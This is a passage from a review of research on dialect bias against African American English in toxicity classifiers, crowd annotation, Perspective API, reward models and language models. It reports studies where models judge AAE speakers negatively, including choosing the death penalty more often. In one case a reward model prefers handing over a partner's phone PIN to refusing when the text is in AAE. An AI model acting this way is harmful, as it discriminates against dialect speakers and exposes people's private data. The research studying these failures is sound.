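| DataMaps, easy | 91.9 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

The dialect-only model had almost no effect. Randomly discarding two-thirds of the data narrowed the gap in how often Black and white authors were flagged by slightly more, but only because the resulting classifier flagged more white authors. Keeping the hard tweets reduced false positives on AAE by three-quarters as much as relabelling did, but did not narrow the gap between authors. AFLite narrowed the gap but did not reduce false positives on AAE. Only relabelling clearly improved both measures, but about two-thirds of the gap remained.

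The same method worked much better on swear words, for which the team did have a list. When the small model counted listed words instead of using dialect, the false positive rate on tweets with swear words fell from 65% to about 45%. F1 also fell, from 92 to 87, which suggests the recorded labels depend heavily on swearing.

### How far the comparison goes

Zhou et al. conclude that debiasing a model trained on biased labels "is not as effective as simply relabeling the data". Their results agree with this, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the wording suggests.

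The biggest gap in the design is the lack of a control with randomly changed labels. The team changed labels only on AAE tweets, and only from toxic to non-toxic. Any classifier trained on the result would probably flag less AAE, even if the changes were wrong. Changing 954 toxic AAE labels at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing the right tweets.

The evidence that the method changed the right labels is a check of 50 of the 954 changes, in which three of the researchers agreed with 84% on average. If that rate holds for all 954, about 150 of the new labels are wrong. The researchers were testing their own method and knew that every label they checked had been changed. They didn't check the 7,306 toxic AAE labels that the method left alone, so nobody knows how many mistakes it missed.

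One of the two judges was a biased classifier, trained on the original Founta labels. Translating the tweets reduces this problem because the classifier is more accurate on white-aligned text, but translation also changes more than the dialect. GPT-3 replaced the n-word with "guy" in one tweet, and "fuck with", meaning to like something, with "like" in another. The Founta definition of abusive language includes profanity that shows "intense emotion", so some of the original labels that the team changed may have been correct under that definition. In those cases, the team changed the definition as well as the label. The researchers say their assumption fails when a translation replaces a word for a social group, because this changes the sentence's meaning. Replacing the n-word with "guy" comes close to doing that, and if the tweet's author isn't Black, the original could be offensive when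 the translation isn't.

The false positive rate on AAE leaves out harmless tweets labelled toxic, which are the ones relabelling is meant to correct. The team found such errors in the test labels. In one tweet labelled toxic, the writer wished they weren't so annoying and said they even "piss" themselves off. The classifier trained on hard tweets correctly classified it as non-toxic, but this counted as a mistake on the test.

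Measuring the gap between Black and white authors requires no toxicity labels, but treating it as bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. If participants of every race tweeted equally often, only about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets were by Black authors. With relabelling, the classifier flagged about 11 fewer of these than with AFLite and about 22 fewer than with the original training. The second difference is more convincing but still small.

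The comparison was difficult to repeat on the Davidson dataset because so many of its tweets are toxic. The easy third was 99.7% toxic, and the team couldn't keep the proportion of labels constant. On this dataset, the dialect-only model lowered the false positive rate for AAE tweets from 24.8% to 22.9%, which is consistent with a drop from 26 to 24 tweets out of 105. The paper reports no relabelling experiment on Davidson, so its evidence for relabelling comes only from the Founta dataset.

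### Who counts as an AAE speaker

Comparing results between these studies is risky even when they use the same dataset, because the teams disagree about which tweets are in AAE. Zhou's team counted 8,260 toxic AAE tweets in the Founta data. Halevy and colleagues, who required a score of at least 60% from the dialect estimator, found only 1,265 AAE tweets in the same data, including harmless ones. Zhou's team seem to have accepted any tweet for which AAE was the most likely of the four dialects, even if it scored below 60%. One of their examples tells someone to "take a day off man", wording that almost any English speaker could use.

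Even with the same cut-off, two teams can classify different tweets as AAE. Xia's team and Halevy's team both required a score of 80%, but Xia's team's figures imply more than 1,600 AAE tweets in the Davidson test data, while Halevy's team counted 74 in theirs. That difference is too large to come from the size of the test sets, so the teams must have applied the estimator differently.

This affects relabelling in particular. If most of the 8,260 tweets contain little AAE, many of the 954 corrections concern ordinary swearing by people of any background. The classifier would then improve for AAE speakers mainly because it flagged less swearing as toxic, which fits what Harris and colleagues found about profanity. A platform could get that improvement by changing its definition of toxicity, without translating any tweets.

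### Newer models

All these experiments used models from 2020 or earlier. More recent work on dialect has mostly moved from toxicity classifiers to language models that write text, which learn from human judgments through a reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts with the same content in AAE and in white mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the AAE texts and frequently scored those texts lower than the mainstream versions. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in AAE. A language model trained on such scores can learn to avoid AAE even if no annotator ever labelled an AAE sentence as toxic.

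*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports more success from changing the model than the earlier studies did. The six open-weight language models it tested tended to continue AAE text in standard English. The researchers identified the layers of each network most responsible for this and found a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to dialect. They then shifted the activity along that direction while the model was writing, with no further training. This improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompt instructions and a light form of retraining.

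The researchers also addressed a weakness of Zhou's experiment, which is that translating between dialects can change a text's meaning. They tested only on examples that annotators found natural and on which the model's predictions were stable. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered the bias most strongly. This doesn't necessarily contradict Harris and colleagues' finding that grammar mattered little to toxicity classifiers, because continuing a text is a different task from judging it.

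Steering could succeed here partly because the right answer is easier to specify than in toxicity detection. A reply to an AAE speaker should match the dialect of the prompt, and a researcher can check whether it does without asking anyone what is offensive. A toxicity classifier steered the same way might treat the two dialects more alike, but someone would still have to judge whether the tweets it cleared were harmless.

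## Studies that changed the annotators or the definition

Zhou's team used a program to correct the labels. Other researchers relied on human annotators instead, and changed who labels the texts, how their votes count, or what question they answer.

### The same comments, three groups of raters

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three groups of US raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five raters from each group scored each comment. The table compares the African American and LGBTQ groups' odds of giving a more severe rating with the control group's.

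| Rating | African American raters | LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +1% (not significant) | +4% |
| Identity attack | +6% | +10% |
| Insult | −6% | +8% |
| Profanity | +5% | +4% |
| Threat | +40% | +22% |

Most of these differences are tiny. If control raters call 20% of comments toxic, a 4% rise in the odds takes that to just under 21%.

Averages across comments can hide disagreements between groups. On about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ group's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was lower about as often as it was higher. Some of these differences are easy to understand. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, marked as toxic a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Four of five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, objected to "I feel the same fear for the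 gay members of my family."

But small groups also differ by chance. If every rater were equally likely to say yes or no to a comment, all five raters in one group would say yes and all five in another would say no, or the reverse, about once in 512 comments. Goyal's team took their examples from the largest differences among 25,500 comments. They didn't compare two sets of control raters, which would show how much of the 12% is due to chance. They stress that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mention an identity group, compared with about half of those with no disagreement, but 67% of all the comments mention one by design.

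Hiring may also have made the groups more alike. Raters had to match at least 75% of the answers on a screening test, and the recruiting company kept the best scorers, which may have excluded people with an unusual idea of toxicity.

Goyal's team then trained a BERT model on each group's labels and compared the three with Perspective API. These are the AUCs (1 is perfect):

| Test set | Control | African American | LGBTQ | Perspective API |
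|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.974 |

The researchers conclude that a model trained on a little data from specialised raters can beat one trained on a lot of data from ordinary raters. This happened only on HateCheck, where the control group's model also beat Perspective, so the choice of raters can't fully explain the result.

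One group's labels can also make a model worse for another group. The model trained on African American raters' labels was better than the control model at telling harmless sentences containing "Muslim" from toxic ones, but worse with "gay" and "queer". The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels was better than the control on all three words. The study provides little evidence about African American English (AAE), because the researchers chose comments that mention African Americans, and few of those are likely to be in AAE.

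*ModelCitizens* also tested how the choice of annotators affects a model. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts, all written by a language model, and the two groups' labels differed on 27.5% of them. Llama 3.1 8B reached 72.3% accuracy when trained on the outsiders' labels, 75.2% on the group members' and 74.9% on a majority vote of both. The test counts group members' labels as correct, which favours the model trained on them. Even so, that model got only two more of the 669 test posts right than the one trained on the majority vote, so including group members on the panel seems to work nearly as well as using only members.

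### What a majority vote throws away

Annotators on a mixed panel can still be outvoted. Suppose a fifth of a dataset's annotators speak AAE and always mark tweets like "I saw his ass yesterday" as harmless, while the rest always mark them as toxic. Each tweet goes to five annotators chosen at random.

| AAE speakers among the five | Share of tweets | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Toxic |
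| One | 41% | Toxic |
| Two | 20% | Toxic |
| Three or more | 6% | Non-toxic |

The minority casts 20% of the votes but decides 6% of the labels. Although every annotator here is perfectly consistent, the dataset looks noisy because two nearly identical tweets can get opposite labels depending on who labeled them.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. One shared network processes the text, and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. The model labels a new text by taking the majority of these predictions. They tested it on 27,665 Gab posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Its F1 was 59.5, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels, and training took 22 minutes instead of 20. The new model's flags were correct more often (59% against 50%), but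 it caught less of the hate speech (60% against 69%).

Those scores measure how well the model predicts the majority's label, so they can't show that it serves the minority better. In the example above it would serve them worse, because four-fifths of the output layers would label every such tweet toxic, and the 6% of tweets that had avoided that label by chance would now be flagged too.

The developer gains a record of how the annotators split. The variance of the predicted votes followed annotators' real disagreements more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence did. This variance, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.05 when the model was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. An 80-to-20 split has a variance of 0.16, close to the average for wrong predictions, so a platform could send a tweet with that split to a human moderator.

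The method needs many labels from each annotator. Annotators of the Gab posts had labelled about 4,800 each, but in an emotion dataset where some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 texts, the model beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses this by clustering annotators who tend to agree and training one output per cluster. It reports better results than majority labels or separate models for each annotator. Clustering would suit the AAE example, since it could find the minority without anyone recording who speaks the dialect.

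### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the classifier's operator decide whose ratings count. They trained a network on 107,620 comments to predict how each of 17,280 annotators would rate a text from 0 to 4, using the text and the annotator's demographic groups and past ratings. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. The text counts as toxic if the median is above 1.

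Suppose the network predicts that AAE speakers would rate "I saw his ass yesterday" 0.2 and everyone else would rate it 1.6. If two of the twelve jurors speak AAE, the average is 1.37 and the tweet is classified as toxic, but if six do, the average falls to 0.9 and it is classified as non-toxic. The program can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which here means replacing four of the other jurors with AAE speakers. This requires a dataset that records who speaks AAE, but the one Gordon's team used records race, not dialect.

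The network's average error in predicting an individual's rating was 0.61, against 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. For Black annotators the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, which nearly closed the gap with white annotators. A version given only annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. According to Gordon and colleagues, earlier work on the same data had already gained a lot of accuracy by shifting each annotator's predicted ratings up or down by a fixed amount. The network may likewise have learned mainly how strict each person is.

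Gordon's team also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original annotators, 74% of whom were white, and they reversed 14% of a standard classifier's verdicts. Some of those reversals may be due to the change of model rather than the change of jurors. We also can't tell from the 14% whether the new verdicts were better.

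### Predicting the target's view

In *Jury Learning*, an operator can write a rule that seats six Black jurors whenever a tweet contains "#blm". *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automates that choice. One model predicts which groups a text might harm. A second predicts how annotators from those groups would rate it, based on their demographics and their answers about their experiences online. The average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 on a five-point scale, down from 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

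If the first model identifies the wrong group, the wrong people judge the text. In a hand check of 100 texts, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of them for 81%.

Fewer than 9% of the combinations of answers in the second model's data belonged to more than one annotator, so a person's profile could work almost like an ID number. Orlikowski's team later found this effect with rare profiles. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could predict the views of group members who weren't in its training data.

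Neither model would help the person who tweeted "I saw his ass yesterday". The tweet isn't about any group, so there is no target whose view a model could predict. It would be worth asking people who talk like the writer, but they are a different group from the targets of abuse.

### Later work on disagreement

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict how annotators would split on a text, how each annotator would label it, or both. The winning team showed a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels. These helped a lot, while demographics made almost no difference. (Another team did find nationality and ethnicity useful with a smaller model.)

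The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, so the results may not carry over to toxicity. Predicting individual annotators' labels was also hard. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, only the winning system did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the systems were not tested on new annotators.

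In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 methods on 46 datasets, several about hate speech. The methods made larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with others, but how much a person had labelled made no significant difference. This is a weakness in methods meant to preserve dissent, although some frequent dissenters are just careless, and no method can predict careless answers. It would help to know how well the methods predict the labels of people who disagree with the majority but are consistent with themselves, which is the case that matters for AAE.

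### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

All of these methods accept the question annotators were asked. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that most datasets never made clear what that question was. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgement, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a written rule even if they disagree with it. Datasets that don't clearly follow either approach are hard to use.

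They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, each of which labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria? Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

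Detailed guidelines had a very large effect, but a short definition had no effect. People given only the definition also disagreed about mostly the same tweets as people asked for their feelings. The workers who labeled the Davidson and Founta datasets received fairly short definitions, so many of their labels may be personal reactions.

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. If a guideline said to mark any tweet offensive if it uses "ass" about a person, twenty careful annotators would all mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive, and kappa would be perfect. But the people who wrote the guideline would have misread the construction, and every annotator would have repeated their mistake. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing a rule means choosing one belief, and that this choice can leave out minority views if the people who hold them have no part in it.

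A written rule is at least easier to fix than the habits of several thousand crowdworkers, because critics can read it and object to specific sentences. An AAE speaker could add a line saying that "his ass" can mean "him", which is close to what workers were told in the priming experiment. The labels made under the old rule would remain a problem, since datasets rarely record which part of the guidelines an annotator relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording this for every text. Founta's team could then have found every tweet labelled abusive only for profanity showing "intense emotion", and dropped that clause without relabelling the other tweets.

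### A scale that adjusts for strict annotators

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, took a third approach. (This is a different Kennedy from the one who penalised identity terms.) They replaced the yes-or-no question with ten narrower ones and combined the answers into a score that runs from supportive speech, through neutral remarks, bias, hostility and dehumanisation, to calls for genocide. They had 11,143 crowdworkers rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with enough overlap to compare the workers' strictness. Their model is

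log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k,

where p_k is the probability that an annotator picks answer k on one of the questions, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder answer. The comment's hatefulness is θ, δ is how much it takes to get a high answer on that question, α is how reluctant the annotator is to give high answers, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to answer k.

When a comment has θ = 1 and δ and τ are zero, an annotator with α = −1 prefers the harsher of two adjacent answers 88% of the time, and one with α = 1 does so 50% of the time. They will often disagree, but the model can account for their different rating habits through α and give the comment the same score whichever of them rated it, while a majority vote would depend on which annotators rated the comment.

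The adjustment can't remove a bias that annotators share. If everyone reads AAE as harsher than it is, their log-odds rise by some amount b on AAE comments only. The right-hand side becomes (θ + b) − δ − α − τ_k, and the model estimates the comment's hatefulness as θ + b. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues note more generally that raters can agree reliably on a biased assessment.

A bias that only some annotators have is also a problem, because each annotator has a single α, which can't describe someone who is strict about AAE and lenient about everything else. The team removed annotators whose answers fitted the model badly. This removes people who click at random, but it could also remove an AAE speaker who is unusually lenient about one kind of text.

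The questionnaire also reflects its designers' assumptions. Annotators were told which words were known slurs, which helps with obscure insults but could lead them to read reclaimed slurs harshly.

### Whose judgement defines toxicity

Some disagreements are about what a text means. An annotator who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult has misunderstood it. AAE speakers should overrule that reading even if most annotators share it, just as French speakers should settle what a French sentence means.

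Other disagreements remain even when everyone understands the text. For example, *ModelCitizens* includes the claim that all Asians love kung fu films, and people judge its toxicity differently. Someone has to choose whose standard applies to texts like this.

Fleisig and colleagues argue for relying on the judgment of the targets, who suffer the harm and are likely to know most about it. One objection is that people may be partial judges of attacks on their own side. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own camp and 49.4% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. The gap is modest and hardly disqualifies anyone as a judge, and it might mean that people are too tolerant of abuse aimed at their opponents. The result also may not apply to race or sexuality, which are very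 different from views on vaccines. The targets' standard is harder to apply to a post that sets two groups against each other, because both are then targets.

Jurors could also be chosen based on the community where a post appears. A forum for LGBTQ people could reasonably want LGBTQ jurors, and its members know which slurs they use among friends. But members of the same group may disagree. Chance and colleagues found that when Black annotators judged tweets containing the n-word, their agreement was barely above the level expected at random. Averaging five ratings from a group's own rater pool can still override a minority within that group, just as a majority vote across all raters can.

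Röttger and colleagues think a platform needs labels that follow its own policy, because it has to treat similar posts alike. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive guidelines for moderation. Their main advantage is accountability, but only if the platform publishes its rules in enough detail. Facebook had not published the 300 pages of moderator guidelines that a whistleblower revealed in 2021.

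Majority labels from crowdworkers don't measure public opinion, because crowdworkers are not a representative sample of any population. Nearly half of those who labeled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela. A representative panel of Americans wouldn't help speakers of African American English (AAE) much. Roughly one American in eleven speaks AAE, so a random panel of five would have a majority of AAE speakers less than 1% of the time.

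### Cost and the final decision

Better annotation can be fairly cheap unless each text needs many labels. Annotators for *ModelCitizens* earned at least $16 an hour and worked for about 25 to 28 minutes. If each of the 828 did one session, the wages came to about $6,000, or 15 cents a label. But Röttger and colleagues warn that getting a representative picture of opinion on a single text takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. At 15 cents each, 100 labels for every tweet in the Founta dataset would cost $1.5 million.

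Asking people to judge abuse of their own group exposes them to that abuse, so Goyal's team limited likely toxic comments to 30% of the sample. Recruiting by identity also requires asking about race or sexual orientation, which Fleisig and colleagues point out may be unsafe where a group faces persecution. They want predictions of a group's views to help decide which texts to show its members, not to replace asking them.

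*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the previous round of the competition on disagreement, calls training on combined labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks. Keeping the votes separate lets each platform decide how to combine them when it uses the model, but the platform still needs a rule for what to remove. If 20 of 100 predicted raters object to a post, it stays up under a majority rule but comes down under a rule that removes anything at least a fifth of raters object to. The second rule would catch more abuse that only its targets recognise. It would also remove more harmless AAE, because 20 raters misreading a tweet would be enough to take it down.

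## Tests of moderation systems and language models that label text

Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, was used outside the laboratory, unlike most of the classifiers in the training experiments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

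### Whose ratings Perspective matches

*Annotators with Attitudes* includes a small test of Perspective on the 571 posts from its larger survey. The researchers split the annotators into two groups at a time, such as men and women, or people above and below the average on an attitude scale. They computed how closely Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with each group's ratings of how racist the posts were.

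For anti-Black posts, the correlation was 0.29 with annotators high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those low in them. The table also shows the differences for posts in African American English (AAE).

| Posts | Group whose ratings Perspective matched better | Difference in correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | High in racist beliefs | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| AAE | Women | 0.22 | under 0.001 |
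| AAE | High in language purism | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| AAE | High in traditionalism | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| AAE | White annotators | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do, but their correlations can't show this, because they would stay the same if Jigsaw halved every Perspective score. Annotators low in racist beliefs probably gave most of the anti-Black posts high ratings. That could explain why their ratings correlate less with Perspective's scores, since ratings that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other measures. The researchers call the comparison a pilot study, which seems right.

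In a better-known test, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Their paper, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, starts from linguistic research on "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that LGBTQ people trade partly as practice for coping with hostility.

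Some of this result follows from Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Perspective is meant to detect rude and disrespectful comments, and a white nationalist can argue politely for expelling people. A low score for such a tweet may be correct by that definition, however hateful the tweet is. The high scores for the drag queens are harder to defend, because an insult that both sides enjoy is unlikely to drive either out of the conversation. In an example from Resende and colleagues that shows both faults, Perspective scored a text containing "The police murder us" as more toxic than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully".

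*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* revisits a 2021 test of four hate speech detectors, two of them commercial services. All four classified harmless profanity such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly, but they classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, and the commercial services did worst. This is presumably because friendly swearing is common in training data and friendly uses of slurs are rare.

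### The end of Perspective

Perspective still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February.

Once Jigsaw switches off Perspective, nobody will be able to repeat the tests above. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving the versions numbers that a researcher could cite. Hartmann's team describe a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.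 A 2021 finding about Perspective and AAE may therefore not hold for the latest version of the model.

Jigsaw also never published who its annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure how much more often Perspective flags AAE but can't find out why. The cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment toxic on either ground alone. An annotator who found "I saw his ass yesterday" rude could label it toxic without thinking it would drive anyone away.

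Hartmann's team have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so some research on it can continue after it closes. Other tools trained on its labels will also remain in use. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Detoxify's developers warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

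### How a model's labels reach new classifiers

Researchers have also used Perspective outside moderation. Hartmann's team found 29 papers that used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models, for example by scoring their output.

Using Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to score the model's output can hide a bias. If Perspective wrongly flags AAE as toxic, filtering removes a larger share of AAE than of other text, and the model learns less about how AAE speakers write. A model that avoids AAE will then get a good score from Perspective. Some researchers also trained new toxicity classifiers on Perspective's scores and tested them against more of its scores, so reproducing Perspective's mistakes raised the classifiers' measured accuracy.

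A language model that labels a dataset can have the same effect, and its mistakes may be harder to correct than those of crowdworkers. When crowdworkers misread harmless tweets like "I saw his ass yesterday", the majority vote usually still labels some of them correctly, and methods such as Mozafari and colleagues' reweighting can give those tweets more influence. A language model that misreads this use of "his ass" may label every such tweet toxic, leaving no correctly labeled ones to reweight. Asking the model five times and taking a majority vote won't help if it makes the same mistake every time.

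The same uniformity helps when the model interprets the construction correctly, because all the labels are then right. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends heavily on how language models respond to dialect.

### What models infer from dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers showed language models a text in AAE or in standard English and asked about the person who had said it, without ever mentioning race. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

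Researchers tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for associations with African American English (AAE), using adjectives from a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three words were also among the top five that people gave for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations with AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people.

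Most of the models responded very differently when the prompts named African Americans directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on human feedback, gave only positive adjectives for African Americans and only negative ones for speakers of AAE. A developer who tested GPT-4 only by asking it about Black people would have missed this bias.

The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. Models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty more often for a murder defendant whose statement was in AAE. Hofmann's team also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or error-filled text didn't explain the results.

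Models also associated AAE with adjectives such as "rude" and "aggressive", and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness. A model with these associations could plausibly over-flag AAE, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about speakers and didn't collect toxicity labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested labels directly and found that models rated AAE text only slightly more toxic on average.

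### Reward models and machine-made dialect

Reward models can also introduce bias. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into AAE using one set of rules for grammar and another for spelling. The models picked the better answer up to 7 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

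In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above a reply with the PIN in mainstream English, but did the reverse in AAE. This looks like a safety failure caused by dialect, but it could also come from the translation. A number doesn't change in translation, so of the two replies, only the refusal would have picked up altered grammar and spelling.

The same doubt applies to the largest effect Mire's team found. All 17 models scored texts machine-translated into AAE lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on the study's 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets with mainstream versions, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

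Linguistically trained readers had rated texts made with the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised writing that no AAE speaker would produce. Mire and colleagues instead emphasise that the human-written pairs had no prompts and were mostly social media posts, which reward models aren't built to score. Both explanations are plausible, and Mire and colleagues recommend collecting prompts and answers written by AAE speakers, which would help to decide between them.

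### Labels that change with the dialect

The audit *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* started from real tweets, which avoids part of this problem. The researchers had a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English and then back into AAE. They asked six open-weight models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. To separate the effect of dialect from the effect of a bad translation, they computed

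P(AAE label = standard English label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label).

The condition kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after back-translation. If translation had changed a tweet's meaning, its label would probably have changed too. The back-translated tweets also had to sound natural to AAE speakers.

On these tweets, the label still depended on the dialect in 13% of cases for Gemma 3 and 48% for Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama figure partly reflects general unreliability, since across all the tweets Llama often labeled two AAE versions of the same tweet differently. Translation may also have removed some swearing along with the dialect. For example, it turned "bull ish" into "nonsense".

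These are sentiment labels, and the audit has no equivalent figures for toxicity. Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the tweets and answered several questions, including whether a tweet's wording looked toxic although its meaning wasn't. The paper doesn't report their answers, which could be very useful for testing toxicity classifiers.

The other half of the audit concerned how models continue a text, and its remedy was activation steering. For each layer of the network, the researchers subtracted the internal activity that a standard English text produces from the activity that its AAE version produces, and averaged the result over 7,000 pairs. This gave a direction v from standard English towards AAE. While the model ran, they changed the activity h in four layers to

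h + β × w × v,

where β sets the overall strength and w is larger for layers that matter more to the model's choice of dialect. To find those layers, they scrambled the AAE words in a text and then restored one layer at a time, checking which repairs moved the model back towards AAE.

Given the start of an AAE tweet and two possible endings, the unsteered models picked the AAE ending 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this to between 50% and 66%, and changed how often the models matched standard English by at most 3 percentage points. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of pairs and the unsteered one in 10%. The unsteered models wrote exaggerated AAE in 35% of continuations, compared with 5% for the steered models.

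### Does naming the dialect help a model?

Crowdworkers rated AAE tweets as less offensive when they were told the dialect. Adding a sentence that states the dialect to a language model's prompt might have the same effect, but as of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this on toxicity labels.

The closest comparison comes from the same audit, in which one prompt told the models to treat AAE and standard English as "semantically equivalent dialects" and to judge only the underlying meaning. The table shows how often each model gave the two versions of a tweet the same sentiment label.

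| Model | No instruction | With instruction | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 76% | 86% |
| Phi-3 | 73% | 74% | 77% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 55% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 55% | 65% |

The instruction raised agreement by 4 points at most, and steering raised it more with every model. The instruction also raised the share of AAE endings in the continuation test by only 2 to 6 points, but this is weak evidence against prompting because both endings mean the same thing. A model that followed the instruction and ignored dialect would not be expected to favor the AAE ending.

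The instruction didn't specify which text was in AAE or which words are harmless in AAE, so this test didn't replicate the priming experiment. High agreement also doesn't mean a model is accurate, since a model that called every tweet negative would score 100%.

Naming the author's race instead of the dialect could mislead a researcher. GPT-4 had positive associations with "African American" but negative ones with AAE, so mentioning race in the prompt might lower toxicity scores without improving the model's reading of the tweet. It might also lower them for real abuse. A proper test would use tweets that AAE speakers had already labelled, and would test naming the dialect separately from explaining its words, which the human experiment didn't do. Models are cheap to query, so this test would cost far less than the original experiment.

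### Giving the model an annotator's identity

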